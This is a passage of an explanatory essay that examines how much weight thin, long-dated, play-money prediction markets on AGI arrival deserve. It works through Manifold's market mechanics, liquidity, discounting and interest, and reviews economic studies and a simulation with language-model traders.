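# How much weight thin, long-dated prediction markets on AI deserve in safety strategy

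## What a thin, long-dated, play-money market is

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. The price of a contract that pays 1 is commonly read as the market's probability of the event, so a price of 0.30 means a 30% chance. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) describes the best-known early case, a University of Iowa market on the 1988 US presidential election. More recently, people have traded contracts on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. AI safety researchers and funders, who try to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, quote those prices alongside surveys of experts.

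Some of these markets are tiny. On the website Manifold, anyone can open a market and trade in mana (Ṁ), a currency that users cannot turn back into cash. In May 2026, its market *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?* stood at 50%. Ten people had traded a total of Ṁ291 in it, and the pool they traded against held Ṁ100. Manifold gives every new user more than both amounts combined, Ṁ1,000, for free, according to its *FAQ*.

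The market closes in 2029 and covers systems publicly demonstrated before January 1, 2030. To count, a single system must match human experts in at least five domains, learn new tasks with little instruction, and do multi-day work of measurable value on its own. Credible researchers or major labs must also widely recognize it as AGI, or it must meet OpenAI's definition: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

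A safety researcher could write that "prediction markets give a 50% chance of AGI by 2030", or convert the price into a date and report the markets' median as the end of 2029. Either sentence looks credible beside a survey of hundreds of specialists, but the reader can't see from it that ten people produced the number. Manifold's markets also typically open at 50%, so the price may be the opening price plus a few small bets that cancelled out.

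### Contracts, prices and resolution

If a YES share costs 0.50 and pays 1.00 if an event happens, a trader who puts the chance at 60% expects a profit of 0.10 per share. The trader therefore buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who puts the chance at 40% buys NO shares, which pushes the YES price down. Wolfers and Zitzewitz call this a winner-take-all contract and interpret its price as a probability if traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care about their average payoff but not its spread. They consider this assumption reasonable for the small sums in most prediction markets. They also warn that "the market's expectation" is a figure of speech, and that this expectation can differ from traders' median belief.

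A series of such contracts with different deadlines gives a probability distribution over arrival dates. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2030?* belongs to a series with one market per year. In April 2025 the prices were 17% for AGI before 2027, 34% before 2028, 52% before 2029 and 61% before 2030. Subtracting each price from the next gives a 17% chance of arrival during 2027, 18% during 2028 and 9% during 2029.

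For later years, the subtraction gives impossible results. "Before 2038" stood at 79% and "before 2039" at 78%, which implies a chance of minus 1% that AGI arrives in 2038. A trader could have bought NO on the first for about 0.21 and YES on the second for 0.78, spending 0.99 to collect at least 1 whatever happened. Nobody had yet closed the gap, which is unsurprising because the sure profit was about 1% and the wait could have lasted nearly thirteen years.

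Resolution is the decision, under a question's written criteria, whether the event happened. On Manifold the creator of the market normally makes it. The creator of the opening example undertakes to cancel the market and refund everyone (an "N/A" resolution) if AGI is genuinely ambiguous at the deadline, although Manifold reserves that power for moderators and staff and tells creators not to count on it. The undertaking changes what the price means. A buyer at price c receives 1 if the answer is YES and gets c back if the market is void, so the bet breaks even when

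c = P(YES) / (1 − P(N/A)).

With a 30% chance of a refund, a price of 50% corresponds to a 35% chance that the market resolves YES.

The creator of the yearly series deleted their account, and traders discussed how to settle the markets in the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* In November 2025 a moderator tied the series to a different Manifold question about the year of AGI. By April 2026 Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?* had fallen from 52% to 29%, and by May 2026 Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* had fallen from 34% to 15%. These prices probably fell partly because a year passed without a YES. Traders may also have changed their minds about AI, or about what a YES requires. The prices alone don't show how much each of these contributed.

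Wording probably matters even more in *AGI When?*, the biggest of the Manifold AGI markets discussed here, with about 1,100 traders and a pool of Ṁ30,000. Its headline year was 2031 in April 2025 and 2036 in early 2026, and at another time it was as late as 2046. The market resolves to the year in which an AI can pass a demanding Turing test, in which human judges question people and a machine by text and try to pick out the machine. One trader sold out after deciding that the question was flawed, because someone has to run the test and someone has to build a leading model that will pose as human, which developers train their models not to do. If the trader is right, the headline year can move later even while AI is improving.

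The headline year is also a mean, not a median. When it was 2031, a trader added up the yearly probabilities for 2025 to 2029 and got 62%, which puts the median in 2029 or earlier. The Information, a technology news outlet, has reported that Manifold's traders think AGI is equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. If that figure came from this market's headline, the report presented a mean as a median.

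### How small a bet moves the price

Exchanges match trades through either an order book or an automated market maker. An order book lists the prices buyers will pay and sellers will accept, and a trade happens when the two meet. If nobody is offering to trade near the last price, the displayed price only reflects an old trade. An automated market maker is a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of any bet, raising the price of YES as people buy it. Somebody has to fund the program because it tends to lose money to better-informed traders. The size of that fund largely determines the market's liquidity, which is how much a trader can buy or sell before the price moves by a given amount. A thin market has few traders and little money behind its price.

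The textbook market maker is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) of the economist Robin Hanson. If traders hold x YES shares and y NO shares, the program keeps a running total

C = b ln(e^(x/b) + e^(y/b)),

and each trader pays the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The constant b is the liquidity parameter. With no shares sold the price is 50% and C equals b ln 2. Once YES purchases have carried the price to p, C equals b ln(1/(1−p)). The cost of the move is therefore b ln(1/(2(1−p))). With b = 100, going from 50% to 80% costs 100 × ln 2.5, or about 92 units.

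According to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, its yes-or-no markets created after March 15, 2022 instead hold constant a weighted geometric mean of the YES and NO shares in the pool. (The current FAQ confirms that an automated market maker supplements users' own offers, but gives no formula.) In a market that opens at 50%, the weights are equal, so the product of the two share counts stays fixed. In an example from *Napkin math for Binary Prediction Markets*, the pool holds 10 YES and 10 NO shares, a product of 100, and a trader stakes 10 on YES. The program turns the stake into 10 shares of each kind and adds them to the pool, making 20 of each. It then gives the trader 15 YES shares, leaving 5, because 5 × 20 is again 100. The price of YES is the NO shares' fraction of the pool, so the bet moves it from 50% to 80% (20 out of 25).

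If a pool starts with L shares of each kind, moving the probability from 50% to p costs L(√(p/(1−p)) − 1). The following comparison of the two rules leaves out fees and standing offers from other users.

| Price moves from 50% to | LMSR, b = 100 | Manifold's rule, pool of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22 | 22 |
| 70% | 51 | 53 |
| 80% | 92 | 100 |
| 90% | 161 | 200 |
| 95% | 230 | 336 |
| 99% | 391 | 895 |

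The columns make Manifold look slightly better than it should, because the two sponsors risk different sums. The LMSR sponsor with b = 100 can lose at most 100 ln 2, about 69, while Manifold's can lose all 100. If the LMSR sponsor also risks 100, b rises to 144 and the move to 80% costs 132. So for the same subsidy, Manifold's prices are easier to move in the middle of the range, where most AGI prices sit, and harder to move near the ends. Kliemann, writing for the blockchain prediction platform Zeitgeist, complained of "ineffective liquidity" in a close relative of Manifold's rule and proposed a version of LMSR to replace it.

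In the opening example, Ṁ100 would have raised "AGI by 2030" from 50% to 80%. A new user could have raised it to 99% by spending all of their free Ṁ1,000. The better-known "before 2028" market had 305 traders and Ṁ150,000 of past trading, but a pool of only Ṁ1,100. If its weights are equal and no other offers absorb part of the trade, about Ṁ260 would raise its price from 15% to 30%.

Limit orders, which are users' standing offers to trade at a chosen price, often make the price harder to move, because Manifold fills each bet against them first. One trader in the "before 2029" market offered to put Ṁ250 on NO at 55%, so anyone pushing the price above 55% would first have had to spend about Ṁ306 filling that order. The size of the pool therefore understates how much it takes to move the price, by an amount that changes from day to day.

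The other defence is that a bet that moves a price away from the truth lets the next trader profit by correcting it. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) reports an experiment that tested whether traders do this. The experimenters placed random bets in 817 Manifold markets, recorded prices every hour for 30 days, and checked them again after 60 days, when the bets still affected prices. In an earlier experiment on racetrack betting by the economist Colin Camerer, the effect was gone within about 20 minutes.

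A market with few traders can still forecast well. Wolfers and Zitzewitz report on markets inside Hewlett-Packard and Siemens with 20 to 60 traders each, and Hewlett-Packard's predicted printer sales better than the firm's own planning process did. But those traders were employees betting real money, with a subsidy from the firm, on business they knew first-hand. The ten people in the AGI market bet with a free currency and must wait more than three years for the result. Manifold lends users mana against their open positions, so less of it is tied up while they wait, but only in markets with more than ten traders, so this one doesn't qualify.

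### Manifold, Kalshi, Polymarket and Metaculus

Manifold defends its use of play money by saying that its users compete for prestige and a sense of progress, and that play money has worked elsewhere. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money and order books. The Information calls them the two biggest prediction markets and has reported bets of nearly $10 million on a single OpenAI model release. Long-dated questions about AI may attract little of that interest. *Mantic Monday*, a forecasting column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, complains that nobody has much reason to solve the problems of long-horizon markets when sports betting pays so well.

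Real-money markets can be loosely worded too. Kalshi's AGI contract pays if any company officially announces that it has achieved AGI, and a claim of "near-AGI" does not count. The price for an announcement before 2030 was 71% in June 2026 on Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a page that resells the contract. The opening example requires third-party verification and does not accept a company's marketing claims alone. The 71% and the 50% are prices of different events, so a gap between them is not evidence that either crowd is wrong.

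Metaculus, which is often mentioned with these three, is a scored poll. Its users state probabilities directly without buying anything, so nobody can move the result by staking a large amount. AI Impacts, a research group that also surveys AI researchers, describes it as a "reputation-based prediction aggregation engine". It scores each forecaster's record and combines the forecasts, giving some more weight than others. Metaculus's question on the first general AI system had drawn more than 1,800 forecasters by early 2026, according to the opening market's description.

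### Scoring probabilities

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a platform prices 100 events at 20% and 20 of them happen, those prices are perfectly calibrated. They may still be of little use, because the 20 events that happened had the same price as the 80 that didn't.

The Brier score captures both qualities. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and the platform above scores 0.16. A rival might put 80% on 20 of the same events, of which 16 happen, and 5% on the other 80, of which 4 happen. It would be just as well calibrated as the platform but would score 0.07.

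Favorite-longshot bias is a failure of calibration in which a market prices unlikely events too high and likely ones too low. For example, if events priced at 5% happen 2% of the time, buyers of those contracts lose 60% of their stake on average, while events priced at 95% may happen 98% of the time. Long waits before a market resolves are one cause.

None of these measures can be used to judge the opening example, which will resolve at most once. The weight it deserves has to depend on how accurate similar prices have been and on what its traders knew that others did not. The natural benchmark is existing surveys of AI researchers. A price like this one adds information if, over many similar questions, combining it with the survey would get a better Brier score than the survey alone. There is reason to doubt that this price adds much. The market's description quotes a median of about 2059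 for human-level AI, from a 2022 AI Impacts survey of 738 machine-learning researchers, and Metaculus's median of October 2032. Traders could read both before betting, and a funder would learn nothing new from a price that merely blends them.

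## What a price means when the bet is tied up for years

Even in a market that settles tomorrow, the price can differ from what the traders believe on average. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, worked out by how much. In his model traders are risk-neutral, and each has a fixed sum to bet whose size has nothing to do with what the trader believes. Such a trader stakes the whole sum on whichever side looks cheap. At a price of p, each unit of money buys 1/p YES shares or 1/(1 − p) NO shares. Every YES share needs a NO share opposite it, so the price settles where

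(share of traders who believe more than p) / p = (share who believe less than p) / (1 − p).

This holds only when the share of traders with beliefs above the price equals the price itself. Manski's example is a contract that paid out if Saddam Hussein lost power by June 2003. It cost 0.75 in October 2002, so on these assumptions 75% of traders put the chance above 75%. At a price p, the traders' mean belief could lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p², which in this case is 56% to 94%.

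That interval is widest at a price of 50%, where the mean belief could be anything from 25% to 75%. The Manifold market on AGI by 2030 stood at that price. The price would have been the same whether all ten traders thought the chance was about 50%, or five were sure AGI would arrive by then and five were sure it wouldn't. A funder would want to know which was the case, and a survey would show it. Manski suggests asking people for their probabilities directly, and paying them for accuracy if they need an incentive.

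Manski's condition also pulls prices towards 50%. If traders' beliefs average 20%, with most near 20% and the rest tapering off evenly to 0% and 40%, the price will be about 26%.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that people who bet everything they have on the slightest edge are an extreme case. They started instead from logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of a trader's wealth is worth the same to the trader. With wealth y and belief q, such a trader buys

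y(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

shares, or sells if the number is negative. Demand now rises in proportion to the gap between belief and price. Purchases and sales cancel out when the price equals the mean belief, with richer traders counting for more. The 20% example then gives a price of 20%.

They also tried other attitudes to risk. When traders' beliefs ranged over ten percentage points, the price usually stayed within one point of the mean belief. The gap was larger when traders disagreed more and when the price was near 0 or 1. They also looked at the eve of the 2004 US election, when a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 0.55 and polls found that about 62% of people thought Bush was more likely to win. Every combination of beliefs and risk attitudes they fitted to those two numbers gave a mean belief close to 55%.

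If a market settles soon, you can reasonably read its price as a rough average of traders' beliefs, unless those beliefs differ wildly, as they may on AGI. Wolfers and Zitzewitz add that weighting beliefs by wealth could even help, if accurate traders grow richer. This argument is weaker for mana, which people also get by betting daily, recruiting friends or buying it.

Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called Manski's paper a red herring, because the case for these markets is that prices predict events, whatever they reveal about beliefs. That's a fair answer where similar markets have a long record. Nobody has such a record for markets on the arrival of AGI, so anyone who quotes one of their prices has to rely partly on an argument about what the traders believed and why they bet.

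Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, list several causes of favorite-longshot bias besides limited budgets. Attitudes to risk can produce it, though only a little of it at the levels of risk aversion that researchers usually observe. People also tend to overweight small probabilities. They anchor on equal odds for every option and adjust too little, which could matter for any AGI market that offers one answer per year. Even weak versions of these causes may be enough, since Burgi, Deng and Whelan can reproduce the bias in Kalshi's prices with modest disagreement and a slight tendency to overstate small probabilities. All of these causes can affect a market that settles within a week.

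### The no-trade region

Page and Clemen extended Manski's model to include the wait for the payoff. In their version, a payoff of 1 at resolution is worth 1/b to traders today, where b is above 1 and grows with the time to resolution. At a discount rate of 5% a year, b is 1.05 for one year and 1.276 for five.

A trader with belief q who buys YES pays p now for something worth q/b. Buying therefore makes sense only if

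q > pb.

Betting against the event means paying 1 − p now for something worth (1 − q)/b, which makes sense only if

q < 1 − (1 − p)b.

People whose beliefs lie between those two limits, in the no-trade region, don't trade. With a price of 0.20 and b = 1.2, roughly what 5% a year adds up to by the deadline of the AGI market above, everyone with a belief from 4% to 24% stays out. The region is 20 points wide (b − 1, whatever the price), but 16 of the points lie below the price and only 4 above it. Someone who puts the chance at 25% will therefore buy, but someone who puts it at 5% won't sell, even though they think the contract costs four times what it should.

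Waiting for a market to resolve costs more for the side with the larger stake. At a price of 0.20, a NO share ties up 0.80 and a YES share ties up 0.20, so the wait costs NO bettors four times as much, and they leave. At a price of 0.80, the stakes reverse and YES buyers leave instead. Prices therefore tend to drift towards 50% from both directions.

Even a trader who is certain that the event will not happen (q = 0) gains nothing by selling at a price below 1 − 1/b. Over five years at 5% a year, that floor is about 22%. A trader who is certain of YES stops buying above a ceiling of 1/b, or about 78%. The table shows the floor for other waits and rates.

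| Yearly return forgone | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 11% | 18% | 32% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 22% | 39% |
| 10% | 9% | 25% | 38% | no trade |
| 20% | 17% | 42% | no trade | no trade |

"No trade" means that b is above 2, so the winner's payout of 1 is worth less than 0.50 today. At any price, at least one side has to stake 0.50 or more, so even two people who are completely certain, one of YES and one of NO, could not find a price that suits both.

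A typical price need not sit at the floor or ceiling. Page and Clemen prove that a small increase in b moves the price towards 50% if traders' beliefs become less common as one moves from the price towards 50%, which is normally the case when beliefs cluster around one value. They also simulated markets of 10,000 traders, some risk-neutral and some with logarithmic utility. In all of them, the wait pushed prices towards 50%, most strongly when prices were near 0% or 100%.

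The shift can be small, though. In the earlier example, where beliefs average 20%, Manski's condition gave a price of 26% with no wait. Adding a five-year wait at 5% a year raises the price only to about 28%, but only about one in ten traders still find a bet worth making, compared with all of them when there is no wait.

With fewer traders, the price also responds less to news. At a price of 50% and b = 1.2, the no-trade region runs from 40% to 60%. If an impressive new model raised every trader's estimate from 42% to 58%, nobody would have a reason to bet and the price would stay the same. A Manifold market could therefore stay near its opening price of 50% even after traders had changed their minds.

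In practice, prices can fall below this floor, partly because traders can sell before resolution. Page and Clemen's model leaves this out because it has only two dates, the purchase and the payoff, which they admit is simplistic. But selling early helps less than one might expect. Suppose a trader buys NO at 0.78 with five years to go. If everyone discounts at 5% and nobody expects the event, the same share costs 0.82 a year later, and the trader has made the same 5% the money would have earned elsewhere. Selling early earns more than that only if other people change their minds quickly enough to push the NO price up faster than 5% a year. A trader who buys NO at 0.85 and expects the YES price to fall from 15% to 5% within a year stands to make about 12%. That trade corrects the price, but it is as much a bet on what other traders will think next year as on AI.

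Patience also differs between people. One trader with plenty of money and no better use for it can push a price below everyone else's floor. On the real-money exchange Intrade, Page and Clemen saw trades above 0.95 and below 0.05 in markets with a year or more to run. They doubt that patience explains all of these trades, since nobody should accept a lower return than a savings account pays. Some of these traders may enjoy the gamble, and others may be using the price to send the public a message. A market on AGI seems likely to attract both kinds of trader.

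### What the money could earn elsewhere

Antweiler (2012), in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, reached a similar result by considering returns on other investments rather than impatience. His participation constraint is that a trader takes part only if the expected profit exceeds what the stake would have earned elsewhere. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, illustrates this with a trader who pays 0.50 for a contract and believes it has a 60% chance of paying out. The expected profit is 0.10, or 20% of the stake, whether the market resolves tomorrow or in five years. A diversified portfolio might earn 50% or more in five years. With b = 1.5, Page and Clemen's inequality implies that the trader would need to believe the chance was at least 75% before buying.

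Antweiler's second point is that buyers and sellers risk different amounts, which again pulls prices towards 50%. At a price of 0.20, a trader who thinks the contract is two cents too cheap expects a 10% return on a stake of 0.20, while one who thinks it is two cents too expensive expects only 2.5% on a stake of 0.80. Buyers therefore need a smaller mispricing than sellers to earn a return that justifies tying up their money.

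The return a bet must beat depends on the trader's alternatives. Someone confident of early AGI might instead buy shares in AI companies, which could return far more than 5% a year if AGI does arrive early. That trader has little reason to buy YES at 50%.

Polymarket's prices allow an estimate of the return traders require for locking up their money. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, point to its market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. NO cost about 0.96 for months, though few traders can have thought the chance of his return was 4%. A NO share bought at that price earned about 4.2% if held to the end, which was apparently roughly the return traders wanted.

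Gebele and Matthes collected contracts of this kind in which one side stayed at 0.90 or above for at least seven days and the market never reversed afterwards. For each length of wait, they took the very highest prices and treated the gap below 1 as the cost of waiting. The average cost was 3.1%, 4.4% or 6.9% a year, depending on how strictly they chose the highest prices. These figures are probably somewhat high, because most such prices still reflect a little real doubt about the outcome. At these rates, the floor over five years would be between 14% and 28%, though the rates come from much shorter waits.

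Modelling a price as the probability multiplied by a discount factor works for the near-certain side of a market, but not for an AGI price near 50%. Over five years at 5% a year, dividing 0.50 by the discount factor gives 64% for YES and also 64% for NO, although the two probabilities must add up to 100%. The blog post *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* explains that a buyer and a seller in a prediction market both put up their full stake in advance, so discounting lowers prices above 50% and raises prices below it. In most other financial markets, a delayed payout just lowers the asset's price.

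Paying interest is the obvious remedy, but Page and Clemen still found more bias in Intrade's long-dated prices even though it paid an ordinary bank rate on balances above $20,000. They suggest that the rate was too low for skilled traders. A trader who expects to make 2% per trade expects to earn more than 10% over five trades, and gives up that return by tying up the money for a year.

Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024. Polymarket followed in September 2025, with a fixed 4% on selected long-dated markets. If a trader who could earn 10% elsewhere receives 4% on the position, the five-year floor drops from 38% to roughly 24%, which is an improvement but still high. Maresca notes that both platforms pay about as much as a savings account, while traders may be comparing the bet with the stock market. Both also pay interest on a position's current value, so someone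 who spends $500 on 1,000 contracts at $0.50 each earns interest on only $250 if the price falls to $0.25.

The evidence so far is encouraging but indirect. Gebele and Matthes find that near-certain contracts trade closer to 1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket, as expected if interest works, but the two exchanges also differ in their users, fees and questions. In Maresca's simulated markets, where the traders were language models, interest restored most of the accuracy lost to long waits. Gebele and Matthes also see a possible side effect of Polymarket's scheme. A trader can hold both YES and NO in an eligible market and collect 4% with almost no risk, so they may demand at least that return before trading in a market without rewards. Gebele and Matthes do not yet see this effect clearly in the data.

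Antweiler goes further and proposes that the operator invest traders' cash in a diversified portfolio, so that traders don't have to choose between betting and investing in the stock market.

Polymarket can also shorten the wait itself for questions with several answers of which only one can be right. If the answers are A, B and C, a trader who holds one NO share on A and one on B collects $2 if the answer is C and $1 otherwise. The pair is therefore worth the same as $1 in cash plus a YES share on C, and Polymarket lets the trader swap one for the other immediately, so only the value of the C share stays tied up until the question resolves. With eight answers, this conversion can shrink the discount on a near-certain NO share to a seventh of its usual size. It would suit a market on the year in which AGI arrives, with one answer per year, but it doesn't help with a single yes-or-no question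 on AGI by 2030.

### Opportunity cost without money

Manifold's regular traders treat mana as having an opportunity cost, even though nobody can move it into shares or a savings account. When they bet on 2030, they give up the chance to bet the same mana on something that resolves next month.

One trader, commenting on Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), reported making about Ṁ4,000 a month on a net worth of Ṁ121,000, which is roughly 40% a year before compounding. This trader had stopped taking bets with an edge below 4%, and described seeing a return of more than 5% on a three-year market but having no mana free to bet. At 40% a year, b passes 2 after about two years. On Page and Clemen's model, this trader would never hold a bet on AGI in 2030 until it resolved, at any price.

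Other traders give up nothing by tying up their mana. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* says that much of the mana supply sits unused in the accounts of very rich users, and a newcomer with Ṁ1,000 of free mana may have no other plans for it. Discount rates on play money therefore probably range from zero to far above any on Wall Street, and the price in a thin market depends on which traders happen to take part. The most skilled traders are the most likely to have better uses for their mana.

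In the comments on *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026), a trader with about Ṁ2 million argues that discounting isn't the main obstacle, because most Manifold users barely notice small differences in expected profit. The trader thinks people avoid long-dated markets because they get no feedback or reward for years and don't know whether Manifold will still exist in 2029. But doubt about the site's survival works like a discount rate. A 10% chance each year that the site closes and the mana becomes worthless makes a five-year payoff worth about 40% less.

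Manifold has mostly used loans to address the problem of tied-up stakes. An earlier version of its FAQ describes a scheme that lent users 2% of their outstanding stakes every day, to be repaid when the market resolved. The stated purpose was to make betting worthwhile on markets that would not resolve for months or years. According to users commenting on *Manifold should lean into the loans system and improve it* (2026), the daily share was once 4%, later 1.5%, and 1% by January 2026.

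*Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues that loans cannot make up for having money tied up in a bet. In its example, a trader who discounts money by 1% per day stakes Ṁ100 on a fair coin flip that settles in a week. The bet is worth −Ṁ6.8 without loans, −Ṁ6.6 with a daily loan of 1% of the remaining stake, and about −Ṁ0.07 with 1% daily interest instead. Interest compensates the trader for the delay, while a loan changes only the timing of payments and has to be repaid. However high the loan rate, the bet never quite becomes fair unless the trader gets the whole stake back immediately.

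The argument is correct, but loans help least on a one-week bet. If 1% of the remaining stake is returned each day, a trader gets back 63% within 100 days and 97% within a year. For a trader who discounts at 5% a year, that cuts the floor on a five-year bet from 22% to less than 2%. Even a trader who discounts at 40% a year, and would otherwise never hold a three-year bet, has a floor of about 19%. If users could always borrow this way, most of the distortion from waiting would disappear.

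Because of limits on borrowing, Manifold's loans may free only part of the money tied up in a long bet. Under the current rules, users can borrow between 1% and 3% of the value of their positions each day, interest-free. Non-subscribers' total debt can't exceed the value of their positions minus existing loans, and nobody can borrow more than 5% of that net value against any one market. A user with Ṁ10,000 who puts Ṁ2,000 into an AGI market big enough to qualify for loans can therefore get at most Ṁ500 of it back early. Subscribers can also take loans on demand at 0.03% a day, or nearly 12% a year, which is expensive for a bet that lasts until 2030.

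The limit on total debt matters most to heavy traders. Once they reach it, borrowing more against a bet on 2030 means borrowing less against a bet on next month. A trader in the comments on *New financial system* concludes that a total limit without interest "just pushes people to invest in short term markets".

Manifold tried paying 5% annual interest on positions but stopped in January 2026. It said that users were creating fake markets to collect the payments, that daily loans had made interest less necessary, and that other ways of spending the same mana excited people more. One user had explained in advance how to exploit the interest by opening a long-term market called "resolves YES" and using it as a piggy bank.

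### When winning is worth less

So far we have assumed that a payoff of 1 is worth the same whichever way the question resolves, but that may not be true for AGI. If AGI made everything cheap, or made money irrelevant, a dollar won by betting on AGI would be worth less than a dollar won by betting against it.

Call the value of an extra unit of money m1 if the event happens and m0 if it doesn't. A trader who buys one YES share at price p gains 1 − p in the first case and loses p in the second. With belief q, the trader is indifferent when

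q × m1 × (1 − p) = (1 − q) × m0 × p,

which gives

p = q m1 / (q m1 + (1 − q) m0).

If every trader believes the chance of AGI is 30%, but money will be worth half as much after AGI, the market price is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.70), or about 18%. The market's odds (p divided by 1 − p) equal the odds traders actually believe multiplied by m1/m0, which is one half here. At the same ratio, a price of 50% corresponds to a belief of 67%.

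The ratio can also exceed 1. Someone who expects AGI to take their job might buy YES as insurance, because they would need the money then. If a dollar were worth twice as much after AGI, a shared belief of 30% would produce a price of 46%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz rule this out by assuming that nobody trades to hedge. *Risk Premiums vs Prediction Markets* discusses a fair coin flip that could trade at 55% between two people because one of them values the outcomes unequally. In a larger market, traders with different preferences would gradually close that gap, because few people care how a coin lands. AGI could change the value of money for everyone at once, which might leave nobody to take the other side.

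It isn't obvious which way the ratio goes for AGI, and it depends on the market's question. Kalshi's contract pays when a company announces AGI, and an announcement alone doesn't necessarily change what a dollar buys.

If humans go extinct, nobody who bet on extinction can spend the winnings, so m1 is zero and the formula gives a price of zero, whatever the traders believe. *Prediction Markets are Somewhat Overrated Within EA*, a post written for the effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety work, makes this argument about a market on whether an unaligned AGI will kill everyone by 2050. It concludes that such markets will lean towards survival.

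*Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024), by an adviser to the play-money site PlayMoney, describes a market on Manifold, where traders bet play money called mana. About a year earlier, that market had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity before 2030 at 30%. If traders had cared only about mana they could later use, the price should have been close to zero.

Austin, who works at Manifold, replied to the effective altruism post that the argument is true but matters little in practice. He wrote that Manifold traders often bet to make the number correct, to inform others or to show that they were right, rather than to maximize their balance. For these traders, a YES bet on extinction is a public statement, and they get their reward while everyone is still alive. Traders who want a profit can also have a reason to bet YES, since they can buy at 5% and sell if frightening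 news raises the price to 15%.

The 30% price therefore counts against the formula for play money, but it is poor evidence that traders put the chance at 30%, because the wait alone could nearly account for it. In 2023 the deadline was more than six years away. Without loans, a trader certain of survival and discounting at 5% a year would have stopped selling at about 26%. Traders who wanted to profit at resolution had no reason to buy at any price or to sell below 26%, so people with other reasons to bet set the price, and it could have stayed anywhere below 26%.

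Reputation behaves a little differently from mana. A forecaster who correctly predicts AGI might gain more standing than one who correctly says "not yet", which would push the price up. Or people might care less about who was right once AGI arrives, which would push it down. For an ordinary AGI question on Manifold, both effects are probably weak compared with the effect of the wait, and m1/m0 is probably nearer to 1 than for a large sum of real money.

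### Which way the errors run

| Source of distortion | Effect on a price below 50% | Effect on a price above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Limited budgets and disagreement | Too high | Too low |
| Overweighting of small probabilities | Too high | Too low |
| Strong risk aversion (beyond logarithmic utility) | Too low | Too high |
| Money tied up until resolution | Too high | Too low |
| Winnings worth less if the event happens | Too low | Too low |
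| Winnings worth more if it happens (insurance) | Too high | Too high |

Above 50%, the delay before payout and a fall in the value of money after AGI both make a price too low. Below 50%, they push the price in opposite directions. The net effect depends on discount rates and on m1/m0, the value of money if AGI arrives relative to its value if it doesn't, and nobody has measured either for AGI markets. If all traders believe there is a 30% chance of AGI within five years, discount at 5% a year and hold to the end, any price between 24% and 45% can persist because no trader would gain by betting on either side. If winnings would also be worth half as much after AGI, the range becomes 12% to 45%. Loans, interest, early selling and patient traders all narrow the range, by amounts that vary between markets.

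## Experiments on horizon, play money and polls

Theory gives a range of prices that can persist in a long-dated market, but not where in that range the price will be. Experimenters have studied parts of this problem by varying one thing at a time: how long traders wait, whether they bet real money, and whether they bet at all or just state a probability.

### Waiting two years instead of four days

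The effect of waiting is hard to measure on real exchanges, because distant events are usually also harder to predict. Maresca avoided this problem by simulating markets in which traders had equally good information however long the wait. Each market had ten traders, all copies of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2, and one event whose true probability was either 5% or 95%. The traders weren't told the probability, but each saw the results of 200 random draws at that probability. One trader might learn that the event had happened in 12 of 200 draws, and another that it had happened in 8.

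Each trader started with $10,000 and had ten rounds to trade through an order book. Afterwards, the traders invested their leftover cash either safely, at about 4% a year, or in something like the stock market, at an expected 10% or so a year. Half of the 400 markets would settle in four days and the other half in two years. Half the markets in each group paid interest on contracts at the safe rate.

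| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth held in contracts | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Trading volume per market | $135,000 | $120,000 | $157,000 |
| Gap between best offers to buy and sell | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

Before rounding, the longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the average error, and interest removed about 83% of that. The error is the distance between the price and the truth in either direction, so prices that were merely noisier would produce the same increase. The 0.72-point increase therefore doesn't measure how far prices moved towards 50%, although Maresca calls it a pricing bias. The result also depends on taking the last trade as the price. If the price is the midpoint between the best offers to buy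 and sell, the increase is only 0.40 points, and neither it nor the benefit of interest is statistically significant.

The fall in participation is much harder to dismiss. Traders facing a two-year wait kept less than a quarter as much of their wealth in the market, yet the price was hardly less accurate. It could stay accurate with so little money in the market because every trader had excellent information. A trader who ignored the market and reported the share of draws in which the event happened would have been off by about 1.2 points on average, and the average of ten such reports would have been off by about 0.4. Even the four-day markets did worse than that, and in every group the price became less accurate as trading went on.

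Nobody has seen 200 draws from the true probability of AGI by 2030. People have different, partial evidence and disagree about what it implies, so a trader who stays away may know something the remaining traders don't. If real traders leave long-dated markets as readily as the simulated ones did, the resulting error in an AGI price could be far larger than 0.72 points.

### Why the simulated effect is so small

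Maresca also adapted Antweiler's model of opportunity cost to the experiment. The adapted model predicted that an event with a true probability of 5% would trade at about 11.5%, an error of more than 6 points. Page and Clemen estimated errors of similar size on the exchange Intrade, from 4.7 to 10.9 points at prices of 20% and 80%, in markets with more than 100 days to run.

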